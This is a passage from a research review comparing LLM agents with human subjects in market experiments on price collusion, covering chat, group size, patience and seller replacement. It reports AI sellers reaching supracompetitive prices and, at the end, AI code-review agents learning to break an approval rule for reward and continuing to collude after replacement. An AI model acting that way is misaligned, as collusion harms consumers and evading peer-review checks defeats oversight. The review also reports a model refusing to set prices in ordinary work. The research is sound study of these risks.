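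Llama 3.3 charged less than people did in the baseline, so its index was below 0.18. GLM-5 with reasoning charged more than people did in any version of the experiment, with a price above 5.28 and an index above 0.41, even though it was given no warning or ready-made rule. The paper is less clear about Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 with reasoning off. In its introduction, models without reasoning charge low prices, but in its results section, the more advanced models as a group charge more than people did in the baseline.

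Most of the models converged on tit-for-tat-type rules with high starting prices, especially with reasoning on. Undercutting was more common among the other models. Only 8% of the rules people wrote for the same task were tit-for-tat, so the reasoning models differ from people in strategy as well as in price.

Reasoning may help because it lets a model work out that undercutting leads to the floor. Alternatively, the model may recognise the situation. Teo argues that in well-known games language models retrieve textbook solutions from their training data, whereas people approximate them with mental shortcuts. That argument doesn't predict which price a model will choose in this game, because every permitted price can be an equilibrium. It could help explain the choice of rule, because tit-for-tat is one of the most widely discussed strategies in game theory. The models are unlikely to have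 memorised the human results, however, because the researchers collected them in December 2025, a year after the release of Llama 3.3 and two months before the release of the other two models.

The pairing also favours high prices. A GLM-5 seller that picks tit-for-tat faces another copy of GLM-5, which will probably pick it too. People rarely had such a well-matched partner. In a second analysis of the human data, Hillenbrand and colleagues computed how everyone's rules from the first supergame would have done against rules from the baseline. Rules from the one-click version raised the price by only 0.63 against these opponents, compared with 1.85 in the main experiment, where both sellers had seen the button. A market in which every seller uses the same model may therefore overstate how much that model would collude with other sellers.

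### How a pool of models came to match people

The researchers also ran a mixed pool to find out how much the pairing mattered. They ran each of the 15 possible pairings of the five configurations, including each configuration with itself, five times. The 75 markets had an average price of 3.55, or 0.19 on the collusion index. The human baseline was 3.43, or 0.18, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.120).

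This result alone doesn't show that a varied group of language models can stand in for people, because it combines markets with different price levels. In the 15 of 75 markets where both sellers had reasoning on, prices averaged 5.20, significantly more than people charged in the baseline (p = 0.004). The other 60 must then have averaged about 3.14, less than people charged.

| Language model sellers | Pairs | Average price | Collusion index |
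|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 with itself | 50 | Below 3.43 | Below 0.18 |
| GLM-5 with itself, reasoning on | 50 | Above 5.28 | Above 0.41 |
| Mixed pool | 75 | 3.55 | 0.19 |
| Mixed pool, reasoning on for both sellers | 15 | 5.20 | 0.40 |
| Mixed pool, all other pairs | 60 | 3.14 | 0.14 |

The pool matches people on average because markets that were too collusive offset markets that were too competitive, so the match depends on the proportion of each. If both sellers had used reasoning in half of the markets instead of a fifth, and prices within each group had stayed the same, the average would have been about 4.2. The share was a fifth because the researchers ran each pairing equally often, which they did to check whether their results depended on who met whom, not to imitate people.

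The pool and the human baseline could still differ, even though the test found no significant difference. Judging by how much human markets varied, the data are compatible with a pool that charges anything from about 0.4 less than people to 0.6 more. The upper end is close to the warning's full effect of 0.70. There is also a hint that the two sets of prices are distributed differently. The test compares how markets rank, and with this much variation, a gap of 0.12 between the averages would normally produce a p-value above 0.6 if the distributions had the same shape.

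The figure for reasoning models is even less precise, because it comes from 15 markets and only two underlying models. If those markets varied as much as the human ones with the one-click button, a 95% interval would run from roughly 3.8 to 6.6, or from 0.23 to 0.57 on the index. We can conclude from this that these models charged more than people did in the baseline, but the interval is too wide to establish a close match with the one-click version. The similar averages (5.20 and 5.28) and the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.489) don't change that.

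A similar problem can arise without any pooling. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a 2026 study of bargaining games, 216 people and several language models played under identical conditions. They achieved comparable total gains from trade but used different trading strategies, a difference that the totals alone would not have revealed.

Mixing models can be a reasonable approach. Horton and colleagues fitted their mixture of agents to human choices before testing it on new games. In the pricing experiment, a researcher could likewise choose proportions that reproduce both the prices and the rules in the human baseline, then give the models the other five versions of the dashboard and see whether the same mixture reproduces the human response.

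This experiment has not tested any model on those versions, so it provides no evidence on whether language models match the human treatment effects. There is reason to expect a mismatch, because the warning advises sellers to start high and match the rival's price after losing a sale, which the reasoning models tend to do anyway. The warning may therefore change their behaviour less than it changed people's. Llama 3.3 sets low prices, so it has more room to respond. Those low prices may also help explain why its neutral advice did not raise human prices, as Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest.

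### Other comparisons without communication

In the nearest other study, *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors*, Ershov and Lyons (2025) collected pricing algorithms instead of market decisions. The algorithms came from programmers they hired on the freelance platform Upwork and from a language model. On average, the programmers and the model both wrote simpler algorithms than the self-learning ones that theorists usually study. In a randomised trial among the programmers, a prompt that drew attention to economic fundamentals helped them write algorithms that set prices closer to the competitive level.

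The biggest risk of supracompetitive prices in that study came from algorithms with a wrong model of demand. Such an error doesn't involve rewarding or punishing a rival, and it could hardly arise in the dashboard experiment, where everyone knew that the cheaper seller would sell exactly one unit. The dashboard tests how sellers respond to each other, while a realistic pricing job also tests how well they estimate demand, so a language model could resemble human sellers in one setting but not the other.

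Other studies that give LLMs the same protocol as people use either the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is a simpler game, or markets with communication. One of the market studies, *Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026), replaces the people in an earlier price-setting experiment with LLM agents and varies how often the sellers can communicate.

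## Markets in which sellers can talk

The sellers described so far could influence each other only through their prices or quantities. When people can also talk, most groups collude, even groups of four or more that compete hard when they cannot talk. The effect is so large that language models would have to be very unlike people not to show it. It is therefore more informative to compare models and people on the size of the effect, how it varies with the number of sellers, and what the sellers say to each other.

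Standard theory gives little reason to expect talk to raise prices much. No court will enforce an illegal price agreement, so a seller's promise to keep its price high doesn't reduce what it gains by undercutting the others. Talk may still help sellers collude, because repeated games have many equilibria and the sellers have to settle on one.

### How much talking raises human prices

In early experiments, letting sellers conspire did not reliably produce monopoly prices. Isaac and Plott (1981), in *The Opportunity for Conspiracy in Restraint of Trade*, let sellers conspire in double auctions, where buyers and sellers can make and accept offers at any moment. The attempted conspiracies had some effect, but the competitive model still predicted outcomes better than cartel models did. Isaac, Ramey and Williams (1984) also let sellers meet face to face, but had them post prices that held for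 a whole trading period. Talk raised prices more in these markets, probably because a seller could not undercut the agreement halfway through a period. The sellers did not know each other's costs or what buyers would pay. Of six groups, one reached the monopoly price, four ended up between the monopoly and competitive prices, and one agreed on a price that turned out to be the competitive one.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, measured the effect of communication in markets of different sizes. Students played as sellers with no costs, in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each seller chose a whole-number price up to 100, and the cheapest one sold to all 300 buyers. The groups played 29 rounds in silence, then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices. The Nash price is practically zero and the joint-profit price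 is 100, so the collusion index, whether on price or on profit, is the market price divided by 100.

*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a similar comparison in Cournot markets with two, four and six firms. Demand and costs were the same as in the Cournot example at the start of this report, and separate groups played with and without chat. The average prices in the first study and average quantities in the second, converted to the collusion index, are as follows.

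| Number of sellers | Choosing prices, silent | Choosing prices, chat | Choosing quantities, silent | Choosing quantities, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Four | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| Six | 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Eight | 0.01 | 0.55 | | |

All 24 price-setting groups charged more when they could talk. In the quantity-setting markets, chat brought average output close to the joint-profit level for every group size. Groups of four score slightly above 1 because they produced a little less than a monopolist would.

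### Why medium-sized groups gain the most

In the price-setting markets, the gain from talking was 43 points for pairs, 75 for groups of four, 63 for groups of six and 54 for groups of eight. Pairs gained least because they already charged half the maximum without talking, which left only 50 points to gain. The larger groups had nearly the full 100 points to gain, but agreements were harder to maintain with more sellers.

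After a round in which every seller charged 100, the market price was still 100 in the next round 92% of the time for pairs and 78% of the time for groups of eight. After a round with a price below 99, pairs returned to 100 in 19% of cases and groups of eight in 1%. Groups of four were large enough that sellers competed fiercely when they couldn't talk, but still small enough to maintain an agreement when they could.

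The evidence for a peak at four is fairly weak, since there were only six groups of each size. The difference in gains between pairs and groups of four has a p-value of 0.055, and groups of six and eight did not gain significantly more than pairs. There is much stronger evidence that groups of four or more collude when they can talk and hardly collude otherwise.

The Cournot experiment shows no such peak. The firms' total profit rose by 168 in markets with two firms, 841 with four and 1,308 with six. One reason is that cheating hurts rivals less in a Cournot market. If six firms share the monopoly output, each makes 8.25 units and earns 408. A cheating firm does best by making about 29 units, which cuts each rival's profit to 238. That is still more than the 200 each would earn at the Nash benchmark, whereas a seller undercut in the Bertrand market earns nothing that round.

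On the quantity index, talking changed behaviour about as much in groups of six firms (a gain of 1.01) as in groups of four (0.97). The gain in money rose from 841 with four firms to 1,308 with six, mainly because six firms earn less in total than four do when they compete. Money is the right measure for predicting whether firms would risk a fine to talk, while the index is better for comparing the behaviour of people and LLM agents.

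Fonseca and Normann illustrate the first use with a hypothetical expected fine equal to 50 points of price. Talking would then be profitable most often in markets with four sellers, because many pairs would do well enough without talking. This could help explain why prosecuted cartels often have more members than the theory of tacit collusion suggests. In both experiments, the researchers decided who could talk, whereas real firms decide for themselves. Some tests of AI agents let the agents choose. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, for example, a trader can stay silent by sending an empty message.

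### What people say to each other

Most of the conversations in the price-setting experiment began with a proposal to charge 100, and 14 of the 24 groups charged that price in the first round with chat. Others would agree to the proposal, and one of them might point out that low prices would earn them only pence. In five groups, the sellers instead took turns being the cheapest, with one charging 99 and the rest 100. This arrangement earned slightly less, but nobody cheated on it.

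Threats were rare and often came only after a seller had cheated. More often, sellers used the chat to restore cooperation. One seller who had undercut its partner apologised and offered to let the partner be the cheaper seller next time. Fonseca and Normann identified 19 cases in which a seller broke an agreement on 100 by charging 99. In eight of them, the market price stayed at 99 or above in the next round, whereas a grim trigger would have ended cooperation in all 19.

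Some theorists argue that this kind of forgiveness should make collusion harder, because sellers who can talk their way out of a punishment have less to fear from it. One group of eight fits that argument. Its members charged 100 for 12 rounds, until one of them cut its price to 99. That seller apologised when threatened with a price war, but cheated again in the next round. Another seller copied it a round later, and each time the group agreed to return to 100. The group finally punished the cheating with a price of zero, but this had no lasting effect, and the price averaged 38.4 over the remaining seven rounds. Across all the groups, though, the ability to forgive does not seem to have outweighed the benefits of talking.

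Quantity-setting sellers had a harder problem, because they had no payoff table and the best output was not an obvious round number. Fonseca and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common in groups of each size. The most distinctive were 25 for pairs, 12 for groups of four and 8 for groups of six, which are close to each firm's share of the monopoly output. Nearby numbers were also common, which suggests that players were searching for the best target. Pairs wrote "I" and "you" more often, while groups of six used the letters that identified individual sellers, probably to rebuke those who had produced too much.

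Sellers raise prices less when they can only exchange numbers than when they can talk freely. Fonseca and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Harrington and others in which non-binding price announcements had only moderate effects, and only in markets with two sellers. Open conversation led to prices near the monopoly level in all the markets. Much of the effect of conversation therefore seems to come from reassurance and bargaining. Language models can imitate both, which earlier pricing software can't easily do.

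### How often sellers need to talk

Human sellers can keep prices high after they lose the ability to talk. Fonseca and Normann had some groups of four play the chat rounds first. The average price in these groups was 89 with chat and 67 in the silent rounds that followed, compared with 6 in groups that had never talked. Practice alone doesn't explain the difference, because groups that played both parts in silence averaged less than 6 in the second part.

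Lee and Hoffman (2025), in *How much you talk matters*, reached a result less worrying for regulators. In the experiment, as described in an earlier version (Lee, 2020), groups of three competed for 20 rounds in a market where the lowest bid won. During the first ten rounds, which were silent, every group's price fell to the zero-profit level. In the last ten, some groups could text before every round and others only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round. All the groups tried to raise the price, but only those that could text before every round sustained the increase and moved towards the joint-profit maximum.

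The two results are compatible if collusion can continue without conversation only after sellers have talked regularly for a long time. The groups that kept prices at 67 had talked before each of 29 rounds. A group that texted every other round had at most five conversations, all after ten rounds of fierce competition. The opportunity to react can also matter. In the Cournot markets of *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (2019), chat made collusion more common at every level of flexibility, but the effect was strongest at intermediate levels.

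An LLM agent could respond quite differently from a human when sellers can no longer talk. If its prompt still contains the old messages, it can reread the agreement before each decision, however old the agreement is. If the prompt omits them, the agreement can affect the agent's decisions only through the prices it led to.

### Language models with a chat channel

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, let two sellers running on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 talk to each other. The sellers' products were imperfect substitutes. The Nash price was 6, and the price that maximized joint profit was 8. The sellers saw the prices, sales and profits of the last 20 rounds and summaries of up to 400 rounds, and they revised their strategies every 20 rounds. The simulation ran until prices settled or 2,000 rounds had passed.

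Without chat, prices settled at around 7, or 0.5 on the collusion index. With chat, they came close to 8 and fluctuated more, and collusion formed more quickly. Han and colleagues suggest that talking built trust, so the agents could experiment with small price changes without starting a price war.

On price, this looks very similar to the human results, which rose from 0.50 to 0.94 in the Bertrand experiment and from 0.50 to 0.99 in the Cournot one. The match is less close on profit. In the GPT-4 market, a price of 7 already earns 0.75 of the extra profit available from collusion, so chat could add only about 0.25. It added 0.43 for the human pairs in the Bertrand experiment and 0.62 for those in the Cournot one.

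Pairs are also a weak test of whether models respond to chat as people do. If two sellers are already halfway to full collusion without talking, colluding fully after they talk will move them about the remaining half, whatever they say and however they reach agreement. Groups of six or eight would be a better test, because people in those groups start near Nash, raise prices a great deal once they can talk, and then often fail to sustain the increase. Agents that kept every agreement would overstate human collusion in large price-setting markets even if they matched it in pairs.

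The instructions may also have contributed to the high prices. Han and colleagues told their agents that the game was not zero-sum, that the goal was not to beat the other player, and that they should actively explore prices to earn more. This could have made the agents more willing to cooperate even before they could talk.

Neves and Bussmann (2026), two researchers at Brazil's competition authority, used the same market with newer models in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*. They compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with Sabiá-3, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI. They ran the experiment in English and in Portuguese under three conditions: a baseline with neither personas nor chat, one with personas only, and one with both. Only the last two conditions should be compared to find the effect of chat, because the baseline also lacks personas.

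The agents kept prices above the competitive level even without chat, and the language of the experiment affected the outcome. A match with human data in one language may therefore not hold in another. The human benchmarks also differ in language, since Fonseca and Normann's students were at an English university and the Cournot players chatted in German.

When the agents in that study could talk, they also voiced concerns about collusion. Fonseca and Normann quote students who propose prices, plead, threaten and apologise, but none who worry about the law. Students in a laboratory know that no authority will fine them, whereas a language model playing a firm may draw on what its training data contained about cartels. Such concerns could lead an agent to refuse an agreement that people would accept, or they could have no effect on its prices. Neves and Bussmann describe the agents as mimicking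 concern. To find out whether the concerns affect prices, researchers need to compare each conversation with the prices that follow it.

### A replication without published results

Lee's replication of the experiment on how often sellers talk is the study best suited to a direct comparison. It puts LLM agents in groups of three under six communication conditions. Half of the groups contain one seller each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other half contain three separate copies of Gemini. There are 20 groups for each combination of communication condition and group type, or 240 in total. Each group plays 30 rounds, compared with 20 rounds in the human experiment.

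Lee released the complete records in May 2026 but does not appear to have published an analysis of them. The documentation dates the simulations to March and April 2025, but Anthropic had not released Claude Sonnet 4.6 by then, so either the dates or the model name must be wrong. Until this is resolved, anyone using the data can't be sure which models the results describe.

The design could test whether LLM agents respond to how often they can talk, as well as whether chat raises their prices. In the human experiment, conversation sustained collusion only when it took place before every round. If LLM agents keep prices high when they talk only every fifth round, they will match the people who talked most but fail to reproduce the effect of frequency.

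It will be harder to learn from these data what happens when different models share a market, because the mixed groups differ from the Gemini groups both in being mixed and in containing Claude and GPT-4o, and no group consists only of Claude or only of GPT-4o. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), mixing models did not change the average level of collusion but did affect which seller anchored the price and which collected the gains.

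In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people could talk to an AI partner, but they played the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of competing in a market. Lee's data include the full text of the chats and, unlike the data from the human experiment, a one-sentence reason for every price a seller set. Researchers studying collusion can therefore check whether an agent that promised its rivals a high price gave a different reason when it set its own.

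## Price-setting markets run with language models alone

Most price-setting experiments with LLM agents include no human subjects, so any comparison with people has to use human data from other studies. In such comparisons, only large gaps and clear changes of direction are informative. The LLM experiments are easier to compare with each other because most use the same logit market, in which two sellers have a Nash price of about 1.47 and a joint-profit-maximizing price of about 1.92.

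### GPT-4 in a market with two sellers

Fish and colleagues checked whether language models could price a product without rivals before letting them compete. Five models each ran three monopolies for 300 periods. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price every time, and after period 100 it earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of periods. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price in all three runs, and Claude 2.1 did not finish two of its runs because it refused to set prices. A model that fails this test could charge too much in a market with rivals simply because it can't find a better price.

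The main experiment put two GPT-4 sellers in the logit market for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts, P1 and P2. Both prompts make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the model to explore. P1 adds that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 permits risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

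Sellers charged more than the Nash price under both prompts. In the last 50 periods, P2 sellers charged 1.69 on average, and their collusion index was 0.48 for price and 0.55 for profit. P1 sellers charged substantially more, in some runs more than the joint-profit price, and earned close to the maximum. The extra information in P2 doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether pricing below the competitor typically increases sales, it answered yes in all 20 trials under each prompt.

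In another set of runs, one seller had P1 and the other had P2. The P2 seller charged less and earned more. The P1 seller charged less than it did against another P1 seller, but prices stayed above Nash. They also stayed above Nash when demand fluctuated at random or one firm had a better product.

Pairs of students who couldn't talk averaged 0.50 in Fonseca and Normann's price-setting experiment. GPT-4 therefore looks much like the students when given P2 and far more collusive when given P1. The match with P2 could easily be luck, because the two studies differ in design. The students sold identical products, which makes undercutting more tempting, and they played 29 rounds, while the GPT-4 averages come from periods 251 to 300. The gap between P1 and P2 is a bigger problem for using GPT-4 as a stand-in, because a sentence or two in the prompt determines whether its average is close to the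 human one.

### Price wars in the sellers' plans

Fish and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 kept its prices high to avoid price wars. In the plans the model wrote for its later prompts, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mention a price war, but 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 come from P1 sellers.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound each market to every period from 2 to 13. They replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new price was 0.039 higher on average than the original, or about 0.09 on the collusion index. The increase was larger for P2 sellers (0.058) than for P1 sellers (0.020), which may mean that P1 already steered the model away from price wars. Sentences about undercutting, inserted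 in the same way, lowered the price by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't explain both results.

This is good evidence that the content of the plans affects prices. Experiments with people can't produce the same kind of evidence, because a human subject can't be returned to an earlier state. But the effect is small. P2 sellers ended up 0.22 above the Nash price, and a sentence about price wars changed their prices in the opening periods by about a quarter of that amount.

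Fish and colleagues also estimated how sellers respond to each other's prices, and they interpret the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment. They estimate that if one P1 seller cuts its price by 10 cents, the other cuts by about 1 cent in the next period, and eventually by a total of 2 cents if the first cut lasts. For P2 sellers, the eventual response is about 0.3 cents.

These responses are too weak to show punishment. In this market, a seller that ignored the future and chose the most profitable price against its rival's last one would respond to a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 4 cents. GPT-4 cut its price by less than that. The estimates come from ordinary play, so they can't rule out a harsher reaction to a sudden deep cut.

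The same problem affects tests that do force a price cut. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) studied agents that set prices by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been and updates it by trial and error. They found that ordinary best replies accounted for about a third or more of what a standard test would have counted as punishment.

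The human evidence on this point is clearer. Students in the 1,200-round Cournot experiment eventually moved their output towards their rival's, whereas a best reply would have moved it away.

### High prices without collusion

Colluding sellers pass up profitable price cuts because they expect their rivals to respond. A seller that misjudges demand may charge just as much without any such expectation, so the average price alone can't be used to tell the two apart. A successful cartel would have no reason to charge prices above the joint-profit benchmark, because all the sellers would earn more if they all charged less. Such prices suggest that the model is optimising poorly or anchoring on a high number in its prompt.

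Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran the two-seller logit market with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to check results from another model. GPT-5-mini made large pricing mistakes in both directions. When the prompt told both sellers to value future profits highly, they settled at 2.31, which is 57% above the Nash price and 1.86 on the collusion index for price. At that price, each seller earns only slightly more than at the Nash price, and the index for profit is about 0.14. When the prompt told the sellers to care only about the current period, they charged 1.05, at which they would have earned about a tenth of the Nash profit. A seller that cares only about the current period does best against a rival charging 1.05 by charging about 1.33.

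In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 treatment from their main experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, again with 21 runs. The results show a milder version of the problem. They describe average prices and profits as both about halfway between Nash and monopoly levels, but the collusion index differs between the two.

| Sellers | Average price | Index on price | Index on profit |
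|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with P2 | 1.69 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 with P1 | 1.79 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini, patient | 2.31 | 1.86 | About 0.14 |

Two sellers who always charged 1.79 would have a profit index of 0.89, so the GPT-5.2 prices must have varied a lot. The median price (1.72) was below the mean, and the median profit (29.2) was above the mean of 27.2. A few runs with very high prices and poor profits would produce this pattern. Most runs probably earned more than the Nash profit, so the result still supports the claim that a newer model reaches supracompetitive prices. It doesn't show whether the newer model responds to P2 as GPT-4 did or avoids price wars, because the plan-replacement tests and the estimates of sellers' responses used only GPT-4.

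In markets with four sellers, *Who Leads and Who Collects* found another case of high prices without high profits. The prices set by four copies of GPT-5-nano drifted above the level that maximizes joint profit and never settled, and the sellers captured none of the extra profit available from collusion.

The prompts may contribute to such prices. Fish and colleagues' prompt states that no customer would pay more than a certain amount, which is 4.51 when a unit costs 1. They included this limit to discourage extreme prices, and a seller would lose nearly all its revenue even at prices well below it. A model might still treat the limit as a hint about what customers will pay. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports a small pilot with the same market and P1, in which newly started sellers running on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna set opening prices near the limit.

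Random choices can also look like partial collusion. On Arslan and colleagues' price grid, two sellers who picked prices at random would score 0.38 on the profit index. A score of 0.4 or 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the researcher also shows that the model can find the best price on its own and that a seller who cuts its price ends up worse off.

### From two sellers to five

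For their main experiments, Keppo and colleagues used an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. A run ended early once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor of 0.95, which is the weight on next period's profit.

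They report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. All four figures use the two-seller Nash price of 1.47 as the baseline, but the Nash price falls as sellers enter. The figures therefore understate the markup with three or more sellers, which distorts the apparent effect of adding sellers, seen only after the third. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) gives a Nash price of 1.37 and a joint-profit price of 2.00 for three sellers in the same market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* gives 1.33 and 2.05 for four, and the formula yields 1.31 and 2.10 for five.

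| Sellers | Price | Reported increase over 1.47 | Increase over the Nash price for that number of sellers | Collusion index on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| Three | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| Five | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Measured against the right baselines, four sellers raise prices by as large a percentage as two do, and five sellers price well above the competitive level. The figure for five is also too low, because those markets never met the stopping rule, and in that case Keppo and colleagues report the lowest of the five final prices instead of the average. The rule gets harder to meet as sellers are added, since one stray price can break the required run of 100 periods, so missing it is not strong evidence that the five sellers failed to collude.

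Going from two LLM sellers to four lowered the index by 0.31. Among Fonseca and Normann's students, who sold identical products, the same change lowered it from 0.50 to 0.06 without communication. Collusion fell in both studies, but four LLM sellers remained far more collusive than four people. Adding a third LLM seller raised the index from 0.73 to full collusion, whereas in the human data a third seller lowers collusion or leaves it about the same.

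Theory doesn't predict the increase either. In this market, sellers can sustain the joint-profit price with a grim trigger if their discount factor is at least 0.39 with two sellers, 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five. A third seller therefore makes collusion harder, although a discount factor of 0.95 is high enough in every case. The joint-profit price for three sellers is exactly 2.00, and the model may have settled on it because it is a round number. One of the three sellers said it chose 2.00 because that matched its competitors' prices. Repeating the experiment with costs and prices in different units could test whether the round number mattered.

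Whether four LLM sellers collude also depends heavily on the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each combination of models. Markets of four identical sellers scored 0.79 on profit with Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 0.24 with a small DeepSeek model. A seller could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others charged the joint-profit price. People in groups of four usually make such cuts when they can't talk, but Claude and Gemini mostly kept prices high. Using these two models in place of people would therefore greatly overstate collusion in a market of this size. The study had no two-seller markets, so it can't show how the models respond to the number of sellers.

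### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues also varied the two sellers' discount factors. Two sellers with a factor of 0.95 settled at a price of 1.80, while two with a factor of 0, which should make only the current period matter, settled at the Nash price. A pair with one of each settled at 1.62, or 0.32 on the collusion index.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion. But the price of 1.62 is close to the midpoint of the other two prices (1.64), so the result may reflect one seller's impatience rather than the difference between the sellers. Testing two sellers with the same, intermediate level of patience would help separate these explanations.

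With GPT-5-mini, the same change lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00, which is much closer to the joint-profit price. Two sellers who both charge 2.00 earn nearly the maximum joint profit, so the mixed pair was probably the more successful cartel, whether or not it colluded on purpose. Keppo and colleagues, however, also count this price drop as weaker collusion.

Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Feinberg and Husted (1993) in which people colluded less when they discounted the future more. GPT-4 did not respond this way when Fish and colleagues told P2 sellers, in 12 runs, that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction, and the sellers' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Mentioning the future may have made the model put more weight on it, although the instruction was meant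 to make it put less. The discount factor of 0 that Keppo and colleagues used is a much stronger and clearer instruction, which could explain why it worked.

In Keppo and colleagues' test of unequal data, one seller saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own results. The average price fell to 1.58, or 0.23 on the index, compared with 0.73 when both sellers had full data. In one run, the seller with less data stayed at 1.60 and did not follow its rival's attempts to raise the price to 1.65. The rival eventually settled at 1.55, close to the price of about 1.53 that would have earned it the most in a single period against 1.60.

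This loosely agrees with the results of human experiments. In Fiala and Suetens's sample of larger markets, information about rivals' combined choices also seemed to raise collusion, although that estimate was fragile. No human experiment in that sample directly matches a market in which only one of two sellers can see the other's prices.

Differences between sellers did not always lower prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a version less than half its size, the sellers still reached a price of 1.78, though they took more than twice as long. Pairing the larger model with a Q-learning program left prices closer to the competitive level, and none of those markets settled within 1,000 periods.

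### Keeping the same rival or changing every round

Theory predicts less collusion when sellers change rivals every round than when they keep the same ones. Experimenters have long studied this prediction in people by randomly rematching them. Arslan and colleagues tested it with untrained language models in an exploratory extension of their study of Q-learning. Four agents either kept the same rival for 500 rounds or changed rivals every round, and each saw the last 30 rounds of its own history. The study measured collusion with a profit-based index over the last 100 rounds.

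When the prompt left out the rival's price, agents with a fixed partner scored higher than agents without one, by 0.38 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and by 0.55 with the 14-billion-parameter version. The difference was positive in all eight repetitions for each model, and it was 0.44 in a repeat of the 7B experiment. These effects are large and in the direction theory predicts for people.

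The scores themselves make the result less convincing as evidence of collusion, because the 7B agents with fixed partners scored 0.46 to 0.48, only slightly above the 0.38 that random prices would earn. Most of the difference between fixed and rematched agents came from the rematched agents, which priced close to Nash. Part of the difference also came from the design, because a rematched agent's history mixes the results of several rivals. When the researchers showed each rematched agent only its earlier rounds with its current partner, its score rose from 0.04 to 0.25, which removed about half of the gap.

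The effect was also unreliable when the prompt did show the rival's price. In that condition, the 7B model gave a difference of 0.22 in one set of ten repetitions and 0.01 in another. If fixed partners kept prices high through the threat of punishment, seeing the rival's price should help them do so. But an agent could in principle work out a hidden price from its own sales, so the experiment can't rule out punishment.

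Two other models showed no effect of fixed versus changing partners. Mistral-7B stayed near the maximum profit in both conditions, and OLMo-2-7B scored about 0.84 in both. Arslan and colleagues did not check whether these two models respond to anything in their environment under this prompt. A model that always charges a high price would fail as a stand-in for people, even in markets where its average matched theirs by chance.

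In the study's main, preregistered result, having a fixed partner raised the Q-learning agents' profit index by 0.27. Prices rose even when the part of the agent that sets them could not see the rival's price or receive messages, and so could not punish the rival. At 80% of the starting points tested with hidden prices, a seller with a fixed partner could have cut its price and earned more at once without provoking a response. Two learners that keep meeting may drift towards high prices together because each one's experiments happen to make the other's prices look profitable. Arslan and colleagues found some support for this explanation but did not establish it.

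### Replacing one of the sellers

A less drastic change is to let two sellers establish high prices and then replace one of them. Cahyono tried this in the pilot with GPT-6-Luna. Five markets ran for 30 periods. Each then continued for 10 more periods in three versions, with both sellers kept, one replaced by a fresh copy, or both replaced.

Cahyono counted a market as collusive once both sellers had priced between about 1.70 and 2.32 in two periods. Three of the five markets qualified, and the other two stayed above the joint-profit price. The three stayed in the range in all 30 periods when both sellers were kept, in 9 of 30 when one was replaced, and in 1 of 30 when both were. The new sellers opened near the price ceiling, so replacement moved the markets out of the range by raising prices. The drop is therefore not proof that replacement breaks up collusion.

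The range is also generous, since two sellers who both charge 2.32 earn little more than they would at the Nash equilibrium. Cahyono concludes that the pilot was not a usable test, because fresh sellers did not start out competing, so persistent high prices could reflect inertia.

Cahyono's main experiment uses a different task, where collusion is easier to distinguish from an agent's default behaviour. Two agents check each other's code, and the rules allow an agent to approve only after seeing the other's complete record of work. The record is too long to send, but approval usually earns a reward. Fresh agents refuse to approve, but many pairs learn to break the rule. After Cahyono replaced one agent and stopped the reward, the remaining agent still approved 56% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one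 experienced agent were colluding within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were fresh.

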